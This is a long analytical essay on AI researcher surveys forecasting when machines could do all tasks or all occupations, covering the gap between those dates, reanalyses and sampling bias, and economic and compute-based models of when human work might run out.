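Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast moved in the opposite direction, from a wait of 122 years to one of 142. If the yearly probability is constant, these waits correspond to probabilities of about 25% and 22% within 50 years. The 2016 figure comes from only 97 people. If individual answers were scattered as widely as in 2023, a difference of three points between two samples of this size could easily be due to chance. The published tests compare only 2022 with 2023.

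Some signs suggest that researchers really had become more cautious by 2022. The 10% date for all occupations also moved later, from 2036 to 2050. Of the 18 narrower tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later by the two new rounds. Part of the shift in task dates was inevitable, because a fitted curve starts from the day of the survey and so cannot place a 50% date in the past. A task that researchers in 2016 expected by 2021 had to receive a later date in 2022, whether or not a machine could already do it.

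If the 2022 date was unusually late by chance, some of the 48-year fall was a return to normal. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for all occupations moved 22 years earlier, and the 10% date barely moved, from 2036 to 2037. The date for all tasks was almost the same in 2016 and 2022 and then moved 13 years earlier, so it is better evidence that something changed between the last two rounds.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

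Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents why they held their views, and they did not follow the same people from one round to the next. In the fourteen months between the surveys, OpenAI released GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Prominent researchers also signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to work on regulation. The surveys cannot separate the effect of any one of these events from the others.

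The wider set of venues in 2023 is another possible explanation, since researchers at the added conferences might have held different views. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates differed by about three months for all tasks and by 6.3 years for all occupations. Even if the added venues had made the occupations date earlier by the full 6.3 years, that would explain only a small part of the 48-year shift. Completion rates also differed, at 73% in 2022 and 95% in 2023, and people who gave up may have held different opinions from those who finished.

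The pattern of changes across tasks is more informative. Of the 32 tasks, seven show a statistically significant change in the wait, all of them toward earlier dates. With that many tests, one or two would be expected by chance. Five of the seven depend on language:

- writing a bestselling novel or story (6.1 years sooner)
- answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5.0)
- transcribing speech (2.7)
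- translating speech in a new language by learning from subtitled films (2.7)
- answering open-ended factual questions with the help of the web (2.3)

The other two are constructing a video of a scene from a new angle and beating the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot. The forecasts for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and driving a truck showed no clear change. Among the occupations, the forecast fell most for AI researchers, who work mainly with text and code.

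This is roughly what one would expect if language models in particular had impressed researchers. General excitement about AI should also have changed the forecasts for laundry and trucks, as well as the answers to other questions, which mostly stayed similar. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had sped up during their time in it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task.

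The new language models, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are therefore the most plausible reason for much of the 13-year shift in the date for all tasks. The case that they caused the 48-year shift in the date for all occupations is weaker, because the 2022 starting point is doubtful and small changes move such a distant date a lot.

### The 2024 round and a survey reported in November 2026

Another survey after 2023 would help show whether researchers kept moving their forecasts earlier as the models improved or made one large correction and stopped. It would also provide a second large sample on the automation of all occupations to compare with the 2022 sample of 202 people.

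AI Impacts carried out such a round in 2024. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace lists it as the fourth she has led and describes the results as "coming soon". The journal article she and her colleagues published in October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds. No forecast dates from the 2024 round appear to have come out by December 2026.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 7, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different for the figures to show a trend, and neither figure is a forecast. Sandle's summary gives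 no date for the automation of all tasks or all occupations.

The most recent published forecast for the automation of all occupations in the AI Impacts series is 2116. It comes from answers that researchers gave in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

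## Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get dates seventy years apart

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to be able to perform every task long before they could perform every occupation. The dates by which researchers gave each a 50% chance were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer,
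 at 11, 21 and 10 years apart.

In the 2023 forecasts, the average chance that all tasks are automatable reaches 50% in 2047, but the average chance for all occupations does not reach 20% until 2051. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The chance that all occupations are automatable by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance for all tasks.

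Different people answered each question, so the gap does not necessarily mean that any individual was inconsistent. But Grace and her colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions on average. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap in the same direction three times. Presumably, many of the people asked about all tasks would have given a later date if asked about all occupations instead. Grace and her colleagues call the gap surprising and write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

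### The gap in the raw answers

The fitted curves extend beyond the years the survey asked about, which could explain part of the gap. The answers Adamczewski published without curve-fitting make it possible to check this.

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
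| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Extrapolation can widen the gap, but it did not create it. Among people who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 50 years longer for all occupations than for all tasks, before any curve was fitted. Among people who answered in probabilities, the median chance reached 50% at year 40 for all tasks, but was only 10% for all occupations at year 50, the last year in the question. A gamma curve fitted to the three occupation medians reaches 50% after about 150 years, which makes the gap about 110 years, nearly all of it after year 50.

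The different final years, 40 and 50, could also have contributed to the gap. Someone who spreads their answers over whatever period the question offers would reach a high probability sooner on the list that ends at 40. But the gap also appears among people who answered in years, and they saw no such list.

### The wording and order of the questions

Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who thought a war or a collapse of research funding might delay AI could ignore that possibility when forecasting a date for all tasks, but not when forecasting one for all occupations.

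A rough calculation shows how much disruption researchers would have to expect for this to explain the gap. Let *d* be the chance that a major disruption comes first, and suppose that it rules out automation for the whole period. Then

chance for all occupations = (1 − *d*) × chance for all tasks.

The average answer for the next ten years was 18.3% for all tasks and 6.0% for all occupations, which makes *d* about 67%. For the next 20 years, the averages were 34.7% and 12.3%, so *d* is about 65%. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to see about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would stop AI research within ten years, but almost no further risk in the ten years after that. The instruction may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

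The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. The occupation group had already given dates for four individual jobs and for an existing occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable. A respondent who had just dated such a hard case could not consistently give a much earlier date for all occupations. In 2016 the median waits for the hard case and for all occupations were only ten years apart, and between 2022 and 2023 both fell by similar amounts.

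Asking respondents to think of an occupation that would go last cannot be the whole explanation, though, because they had already given dates for surgeons and AI researchers that conflict with the task forecast. In the 2023 results of Grace and colleagues, both jobs have a later 50% date than all tasks. Different groups gave the two forecasts, and one expected machines to do all tasks, including AI research, before the other expected them to replace AI researchers.

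The task forecasts also contain a smaller conflict. Respondents dated 38 of the survey's 39 narrower tasks earlier than "all tasks", but they dated one, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, later. The later date is defensible, because a machine could outperform every mathematician without solving a problem that no mathematician had solved. The same defense does not work for surgeons and AI researchers, because people already do those jobs.

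These results would make sense if people asked about "every task" form a general impression of AI progress, while people asked about particular jobs look for obstacles to automating them. A researcher who has just considered what a surgeon does may notice difficulties that "every task" does not bring to mind. Nobody has tested this by asking the task group to name a task that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen.

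### What respondents may have understood by an occupation

Some respondents may think an occupation is more than its tasks. A list of an engineer's tasks might include calculating a load and writing a report, but leave out deciding which problem matters or noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. If respondents take "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, they could expect machines to do all such tasks before any machine can do the engineer's job. The forecasts for individual jobs fit this idea fairly well, because truck driving and retail sales have much earlier dates than surgery and AI research.

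It is less clear that putting the tasks together should take another 69 years, because machines would by then be better and cheaper than people at research and engineering tasks and could help solve the remaining problems. The survey also asked respondents how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans in all professions 30 years after machines could do every task. The median answer was 60%. By that answer, AI would probably meet a higher standard than full automation in less than half the time between the two forecasts. This comparison is weaker because the paper describes the question inconsistently, using "all professions" in its main text and "all tasks" in a chart caption.

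Slow progress in robotics could delay some respondents' dates for "all occupations", but most of them do not seem to have had it in mind. It would explain the gap if "task" made respondents think of mental work, while "occupation" included physical work that they expected robots to take longer to automate. But none of the manual trades was among the five groups that respondents most often expected to be automated last.

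Respondents may also have mistakenly included time for adoption in their occupation dates. Both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the labor market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupation forecast that way, as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The forecast for truck drivers, around 2035, suggests that respondents did not make this mistake for every job, since replacing all the world's truck drivers in twelve years would be very fast. But they saw the phrase "full automation of labor" only after the questions about individual jobs, so they could have started making the mistake then.

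Respondents may also have counted occupations that do not yet exist, which could delay the date for "all occupations" by a long time. The 2016 answers give little support to this. One question asked about an existing occupation that would be among the last automated, so people who expected new jobs to cause a long delay should have dated all occupations well after it. Instead, the median wait for all occupations was ten years shorter than the wait for that one occupation. New work also brings new tasks, and it is unclear why respondents would include future work in one question but not the other.

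### The difficulty of "all"

People often overestimate the chance that many things will all happen. Suppose that ten occupations each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2080 and that the ten outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten are automatable is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If each of 20 occupations had a 90% chance of being automatable by a given date, and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 12% chance that all 20 were automatable by then. The real outcomes are not independent, because the same advance in AI could make many jobs automatable at once. At the extreme, if all 20 became automatable together, the chance for the full set would still be 90%.

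This helps explain why a careful forecaster might date the automation of all occupations much later than that of a typical occupation. It does not explain why the date for all tasks is earlier. There are far more tasks than occupations, so multiplying the probabilities for every task would give a lower chance of full automation by a given year, and so a later date, than multiplying those for every occupation.

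The calculation could matter indirectly if the survey led only one group to think about it. Respondents in the occupation group estimate dates for four jobs and then look for one that will be automated last, which reminds them that "all" includes the hardest case. "All tasks" also includes the hardest case, but the task question doesn't remind respondents of this. The gap would then come from the order of the questions, and the task forecast would probably be too early by the respondents' own standards.

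### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The published data suggest that extrapolation, the different final years and future occupations are not the main causes of the gap. The data cannot separate the effects of the word "occupation", the disruption clause and the preceding questions, because those three differences always occurred together.

A survey could independently vary the question, the instruction about disruption and the preliminary examples. Half of the respondents would give a date for all tasks and the other half for all occupations. Within each half, a random half would see the instruction about disruption. A random half of each resulting group would first give dates for four tasks, or four jobs in the occupation version, and name one that would be among the last. This gives eight versions. With as many participants as answered the two questions in 2023, about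 311 people would receive each version, and each of the three comparisons would be between two groups of about 1,244.

If respondents gave later dates whenever they had considered examples first, whether the question said "task" or "occupation", the order of the questions would be responsible. If "occupation" produced later dates than "task" in all four pairs of otherwise identical versions, respondents must understand the two words differently. Asking another group for both dates, in random order, would show how many people give inconsistent answers when they can see both questions. Interviewers could ask people to talk through their answers to find out whether they were thinking of adoption or future jobs. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having people think aloud as they take the survey.

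### Asking for years or for probabilities

The survey's forecasts for the same event also varied with the form of the answer. In the 2023 survey, the average curve for all tasks reached 50% in 2040 among the 875 people who gave years and in 2057, twice as far away, among the 837 who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, so it would change if more respondents received one form than the other.

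The raw medians for all tasks differ by the same factor of two. People who gave years put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20, while those who gave probabilities put them at 10 and 40 years. For all occupations, the two groups were proportionally closer on the 10% chance, which the first group put at 40 years and the second at 50. They may have disagreed more about the 50% chance, but no one in the second group gave a probability for any year after the 50th.

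The effect is just as clear for ordinary jobs. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median chance of automation by 2043 was 50% among people who gave probabilities, but about 85% of those who gave years said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

The reason for this is uncertain. Asking for the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance may suggest that the event will happen and that only its timing is in doubt. Asking for the chance by each of several listed years makes it easy to enter 0% several times. Whatever the reason, researchers do not seem to have a settled probability curve in mind that they report in answer to both questions. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even the average answer may be a poor guide to when the event will happen.

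Forecasts depend more on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations than on whether people answer in years or probabilities. Among people who answered in years, asking about "all occupations" instead of "all tasks" multiplied the median wait for a 50% chance of automation by 3.5. For all tasks, switching between years and probabilities changed the average forecast by a factor of two.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

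In December 2024 Tom Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 answers that used different methods to fit the individual curves, combine them and display the result. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended it to readers, and Adamczewski says the organization plans to use his code for later rounds.

Adamczewski began with the fitted curves, which usually miss at least one of a respondent's three answers. The original least-squares fit treats a five-point error near 50% the same as one near 100%, even though the error near 100% changes the odds far more. Moving from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while moving from 94% to 99% changes them from about 16:1 to 99:1. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

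A better measure of error, he argues, is the log loss. For a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q*, it is

−[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)].

This grows rapidly when the curve gives a probability near 100% to something the respondent doubted. For his main results he avoided the problem by using more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither change affected the combined forecast much, so the poor individual fits are not a reason to reject the published dates.

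The method of combining the respondents' curves made more difference. Grace and her colleagues had averaged the probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski took the median. For all occupations, the median curve starts lower and rises more steeply. In the early years, a minority of respondents with high probabilities pulls the average above the median. By 2200 the median is higher than the average, and by 2500 it is far higher, because most respondents' curves are then close to 100% while a minority with lower probabilities pulls the average down.

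Adamczewski also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, this method gives about 3.2%. If the first person instead says 0.1%, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. He chose the median largely for convenience, since it produces the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. He said he had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

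Readers could mistake the bootstrap interval around the average for the range of opinion, so his charts show the middle half of respondents instead. He is most confident in this change.

Finally, he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, resampling the occupation answers to give both questions equal weight. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He summarizes it as the median expert's view, though he notes that no expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103. Experts still disagreed widely, with the middle half of the individual curves ranging from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103.

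The 80% date is earlier than both dates from the original method, 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. Pooling alone could not have caused this, because an average of two curves lies between them and so cannot reach 80% before the earlier one does. Since the new curve-fitting had little effect, the early date must come mainly from using the median, the choice Adamczewski is least confident in.

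### Whether to pool the two questions

Adamczewski argues that the answers should be pooled because the questions describe the same event in different words. The original analysis already pools answers given in years with answers given in probabilities, although those also differ greatly, and he sees no reason to treat the task and occupation questions differently.

He also argues that readers will remember a single date whatever the researchers do. Of the first 20 articles Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for full human-level performance. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both dates. In practice, publishing the results separately had made the tasks date, 2047, the survey's best-known answer and left the occupations date, 2116, largely unseen.

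If respondents thought of tasks and occupations as different events, the pooled date of 2073 describes neither. If both groups were thinking of the same event, their answers depended heavily on wording, and there is no particular reason why the truth should lie halfway between them. The pooled date also depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally, and giving more weight to tasks would make it earlier.

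Adamczewski accepts that one could describe expert opinion as "undefined or unstable" rather than divided, and he thinks the separate results should remain available. Pooling the results is reasonable for a reader who wants a single summary of the survey. For the automation of all occupations, the relevant answer is still 2116, with the warning that a logically similar question produced 2047. Showing only the pooled date of 2073 would hide the best evidence that neither date is very reliable.

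### Who answers, and whether researchers can forecast

Critics have also questioned the sample. Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and their views may be unusual. This could shift both dates, but it cannot explain the gap between them, because the group asked about tasks and the group asked about occupations came from the same pool of participants.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to the critics on the AI Impacts blog on October 31, 2025, arguing that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable 2025 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

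The characteristics of those who answered matter more than the response rate, because a normal rate does not rule out bias. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with the date people gave for all tasks.

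Forecasts differed by region. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than the others did, and they were 84% as likely as average to respond. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% at an equal response rate. Correcting for that seven-point difference would move the combined date by less than a year, which is small compared with the effect of rewording the question.

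Differences of opinion that do not follow career or region are harder to detect. People who worry about advanced AI might be more willing to take part, and people who dislike such surveys might refuse. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that few participants had a special interest in it. Only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when human-level AI might arrive. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

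Grace's most direct check compares estimates of the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. People who had thought little about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median probability, 5%, as respondents overall. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the risk figure. It is much weaker evidence about the dates, because people who agree about a danger may still disagree about its timing, and Grace does not report the same check for the automation of all occupations. She acknowledges that some non-response bias probably remains, and suggests that paying some people much more than $50 could help measure it.

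The harder objection is that AI researchers may be unable to forecast such events at all, since knowing the technology does not make them good at judging probabilities decades ahead. Grace largely concedes the point. She lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses, and notes that when experts disagree this much, most of them must be far from the truth. The average could still be fairly accurate if forecasts that are too early offset those that are too late, but averaging more forecasts does not remove an error that most of them share.

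Grace argues that asking for these dates is still worthwhile because governments must act on some view of the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates and using them to decide what needs closer study.

Some forecasts from the 2024 round have now been published, and one shows that researchers can share a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of these problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecast was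 almost 28 years too late, but a proof requires no physical work, so the error is only weak evidence about the dates for surgeons or nurses.

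## Economic models of when new human work would run out

Survey respondents can give a date for full automation without explaining how it would happen. An economist building a model has to specify how fast machines take over tasks, whether new tasks appear, and what it costs to use a machine instead of a person. The resulting date is no more reliable than those assumptions, but anyone can change one of them and see how much the date changes.

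In some models, people keep inventing work that machines cannot yet do, and whether human work runs out depends on how fast they invent it. In others, the set of human tasks is fixed, and machines can do all of them once they have enough computing power. Almost all the calendar dates come from the second kind of model.

### A race along a line of tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models displacement and reinstatement as a race between two kinds of innovation. It places all the tasks in the economy on a line, from those where people have the smallest advantage over machines to those where they have the largest. Machines do every task up to the automation frontier, *I*, which is the last task they can do. People do the remaining tasks, up to the frontier of new tasks, *N*, at the end of the line.

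The line always runs from *N* − 1 to *N*, so its length stays at 1. When someone invents a new task, *N* moves to the right and the oldest task drops off the left end. In the textile industry, new tasks have included computerized design and market research. When engineers automate another task, *I* moves to the right.

In the simplest version, each task always accounts for the same share of the value produced. Labor's share of income is then

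labor share = *N* − *I*.

If *N* is 10 and *I* is 9.6, people do 40% of tasks and earn 40% of income. If both *N* and *I* rise by 0.01 over the next year, machines take over another 1% of tasks, but the gap between *N* and *I* is still 0.4, so automation can continue like this forever without using up human work.

Changes in wages return the frontiers to a steady distance after a burst of automation. When machines take over many tasks at once, the displaced workers compete for the remaining ones, which makes labor cheaper relative to machines. Inventors then gain less from automating the next task and more from devising new tasks for people, so *I* grows more slowly and *N* grows faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that under some conditions this produces a stable path on which the two kinds of innovation advance together.

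The distance closes completely if the long-run cost of using capital is low enough relative to wages. It then still pays to automate the next task even after wages have fallen, so the economy ends up automating everything. The 2018 model therefore allows for either an end to human work or an endless supply of it, depending on relative costs.

The stabilizing force also depends on people being better suited than machines to new tasks. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo note that some new tasks, such as automated detection, suit machines better from the start, but they set these aside. That was reasonable for looms and industrial robots, which could not learn a newly invented job. An AI system that learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as a newly hired person would be different. Every advance in *N* would also advance *I*, so inventing more work would not keep the two frontiers apart.

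### How two rates produce a date

Suppose people do 40% of tasks today and new tasks add one percentage point a year. If machines also take over one point a year, the distance stays at 40 points and the end never comes. If machines take over three points a year, people lose two points a year on balance, and the last human task goes after 20 years. In general, the time left is

*T* = *s* / (*a* − *n*),

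where *s* is the share of tasks that people do now, *a* is the number of points that machines take over each year, and *n* is the number that new tasks add. If *a* is no larger than *n*, there is no end date.

| Points automated per year | Time left if new tasks add 1 point a year | Time left if new tasks add 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never ends | never ends |
| 1.5 | 80 years | never ends |
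| 2 | 40 years | never ends |
| 3 | 20 years | 40 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 13 years |

The date depends on the difference between the rate of automation and the rate at which new tasks appear, so it is much less certain than either rate. For example, an economist might estimate automation at two percentage points a year and new tasks at one, each give or take half a point. Even these fairly precise estimates are compatible with human work running out in 20 years or never running out.

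Nobody has measured either rate for general-purpose AI. Assuming constant rates is also a simplification. Falling wages could slow automation and delay the point when new human work runs out, while AI systems that help develop better AI could bring it forward.

### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States

The closest thing to a measurement is Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 study of earlier machines, which estimated how much displacement and reinstatement changed the demand for labor in the United States each year. They measured labor demand as the total wages private employers paid, divided by the population.

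| Yearly effect on US labor demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total growth, including higher productivity | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the first four decades after the Second World War, new tasks increased demand for labor almost exactly as much as automation reduced it. After 1987, the two effects together reduced labor demand by 0.35% a year, or about 10% over the whole period. In manufacturing, displacement by automation reduced labor demand by about 1.1% a year.

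Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from labor's share of income in each industry, rather than by counting tasks. They used 43 industries for the earlier period and 61 for the later one. They first worked out how much of the change in that share could be due to the prices of labor and capital. Over each five-year window, they then attributed any remaining fall in the share to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks.

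If an industry automated old tasks and created new ones in the same five years, the table therefore shows only the difference, and both effects may have been larger than it suggests. The method also relies on competitive markets. If firms gained the power to charge higher prices, labor's share would fall and the method would wrongly count that as automation.

Nineteenth-century history gives some support to people who expect new work to keep pace with automation. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms adopted horse-powered reapers and harvesters, labor's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. In industry, which employed a growing share of workers, labor's share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo connect that rise to new factory and clerical jobs, and find no equivalent after 1987.

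These estimates cannot be used as the rates in the formula, because they are percentages of labor demand and the formula needs percentage points of tasks. They do indicate how large a break with the past an early date would require. If the net loss of 0.35% a year continued for another century, labor demand would be about 30% lower than it would otherwise be. Full automation by the 2040s would require AI to displace work many times faster than earlier machines did, or people to lose their advantage in new tasks.

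### Whether the hardest human task has a limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs contain no fundamentally new work, because innovation only recombines a fixed set of basic tasks. These "atomistic" tasks are far smaller than the tasks in O\*NET. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, planning a lecture, noticing confusion on students' faces and keeping track of the plan. A prompt engineer decides what result to aim for, writes a request, reads the output and judges whether to try again. The job is new, but people did all of these things long before generative AI.

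This is a strong argument about what machines could eventually do, since people learn new jobs with the same brains they had before, but a weaker one about when machines will do it. A machine that can perform each basic task separately may still cost more than a person or be worse at combining the tasks in an unfamiliar job. People would keep an advantage in new work until that changed.

Korinek and Suh rank the basic tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level grows exponentially, as computing power has. Whether automation finishes depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

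If the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do starts at 39% and shrinks by 1% a year, so it would still be about 14% after a century and would never reach zero.

If complexity has a limit, perhaps because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, machines eventually pass it. Korinek and Suh assume that the remaining share then falls in a straight line from 39% to zero, over 20 years in their baseline scenario (about two percentage points a year) and over 5 years in an aggressive one (about eight points a year).

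The 20 and 5 years are inputs to the model, so citing these scenarios as economic evidence for full automation by the 2040s would be circular. Korinek and Suh took both figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who estimated in May 2023 that artificial general intelligence might arrive within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Korinek's summary of the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also presents the 20 years as Hinton's upper figure. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence as the ability to perform all tasks that people can perform, but their baseline model concentrates on cognitive tasks.

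### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh do derive what happens to wages. Labor stays scarce, and wages high, as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labor for each remaining one. If machines can do a share *Φ* of tasks, and the economy has *K* units of capital and *L* of labor, that scarcity ends when

*Φ* = *K* / (*K* + *L*).

Beyond this point, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

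With equal amounts of capital and labor, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labor, it happens when machines can do 91% of tasks, and wages fall more steeply. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

The simulated economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. If capital stayed at that level, wages would reach their lowest point at 82% automation, which the aggressive scenario reaches in a little under three years. In the full simulation, where people also save and build more machines, wages collapse after about three years, two years before full automation. In the 20-year scenario, wages first rise slightly but also collapse before the 20 years are over. The economy then grows by 18% a year in the long run.

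Wages can also collapse even if full automation never comes. With the same settings and no limit on task complexity, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, wages grow more slowly because the economy cannot build machines quickly enough to keep labor scarce. Above 18%, wages fall to the machine level and stay there, even though some tasks always remain that machines cannot do.

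Korinek and Suh also simulate a wave of automation that stops before the hardest tasks. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9, once enough new capital has made labor scarce again. An observer in year 5 could easily mistake the wage collapse for a sign that full automation was approaching.

Other assumptions matter as much as the pace of automation. If land or minerals are in fixed supply and account for 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything.

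People can also keep working after full automation. In the basic model, machines and workers are then interchangeable, and labor's share of income is *L* / (*K* + *L*). With ten units of capital per unit of labor, that is about 9%. At 18% growth, capital increases tenfold in about 13 years, which reduces labor's share to about 1%. Wages stay constant after their initial collapse, and almost all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

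Restrepo made a more general version of this argument in 2025. In his model, as computing power expands, computers take over all the work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the other work. Their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Because computing power grows faster than the number of workers, labor's share of income approaches zero, even though people still have jobs.

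### Dates from computing power

A modeler can calculate a date, instead of taking one from another source, by estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI system that can do everything and how soon anyone could afford it. Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2023 report on how quickly AI could take over cognitive work. The research group Epoch AI built on it in *GATE* (2025), which links AI development to a model of the world economy.

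Both models measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. Better algorithms do more with each operation, so the models count "effective" operations, the number that would have been needed with the algorithms of a fixed starting year.

Davidson's median estimate for training artificial general intelligence was about 10³⁶ operations. He also introduced the "FLOP gap", the distance between the amount of computation at which AI starts to significantly affect the economy and the amount at which it can do everything. The larger the gap, the more gradual the change. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, partly because AI would speed up its own development. Converting this into a calendar date also requires an estimate of when AI will reach 20%.

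In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective computation *C*:

share = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *C*₁ − log *C*₀).

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks that machines can do at the start, 10% by default. Automation starts to increase when computation reaches *C*₀ and is complete at *C*₁. By default, *C*₀ is about 10³⁰·⁶ and *C*₁ is 10³⁶·⁵, so each tenfold increase in computation automates another 15% of tasks.

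Epoch AI's researchers assumed both the straight line and its end point. They took the end point, 10³⁶·⁵, from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ instead. The model calculates how fast the economy reaches that point. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, computer chips, research and other investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Automation raises output, which pays for more computation.

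A simpler calculation shows roughly how much the end point matters. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. According to *GATE*, computation on current trends grows about 100,000-fold per decade, and past progress in algorithms has added about another factor of 10,000. The calculation assumes that both trends continue, but that algorithms stop improving once they are 10,000 times as efficient, the model's default ceiling.

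| Effective operations needed to automate all tasks | Year in which a training run reaches that size |
|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2033 |
| 10³⁶·⁵ (default) | 2038 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2047 |

These years come from extending trends, not from the full model, in which investment speeds up or slows down with the economy. In these extrapolations, varying a single input across its permitted range can move the date by 14 years. Without progress in algorithms, the default date would be 2046 instead of 2038. Letting AI systems use more computation while they work, which can partly make up for a smaller training run, would bring the default date forward to about 2034.

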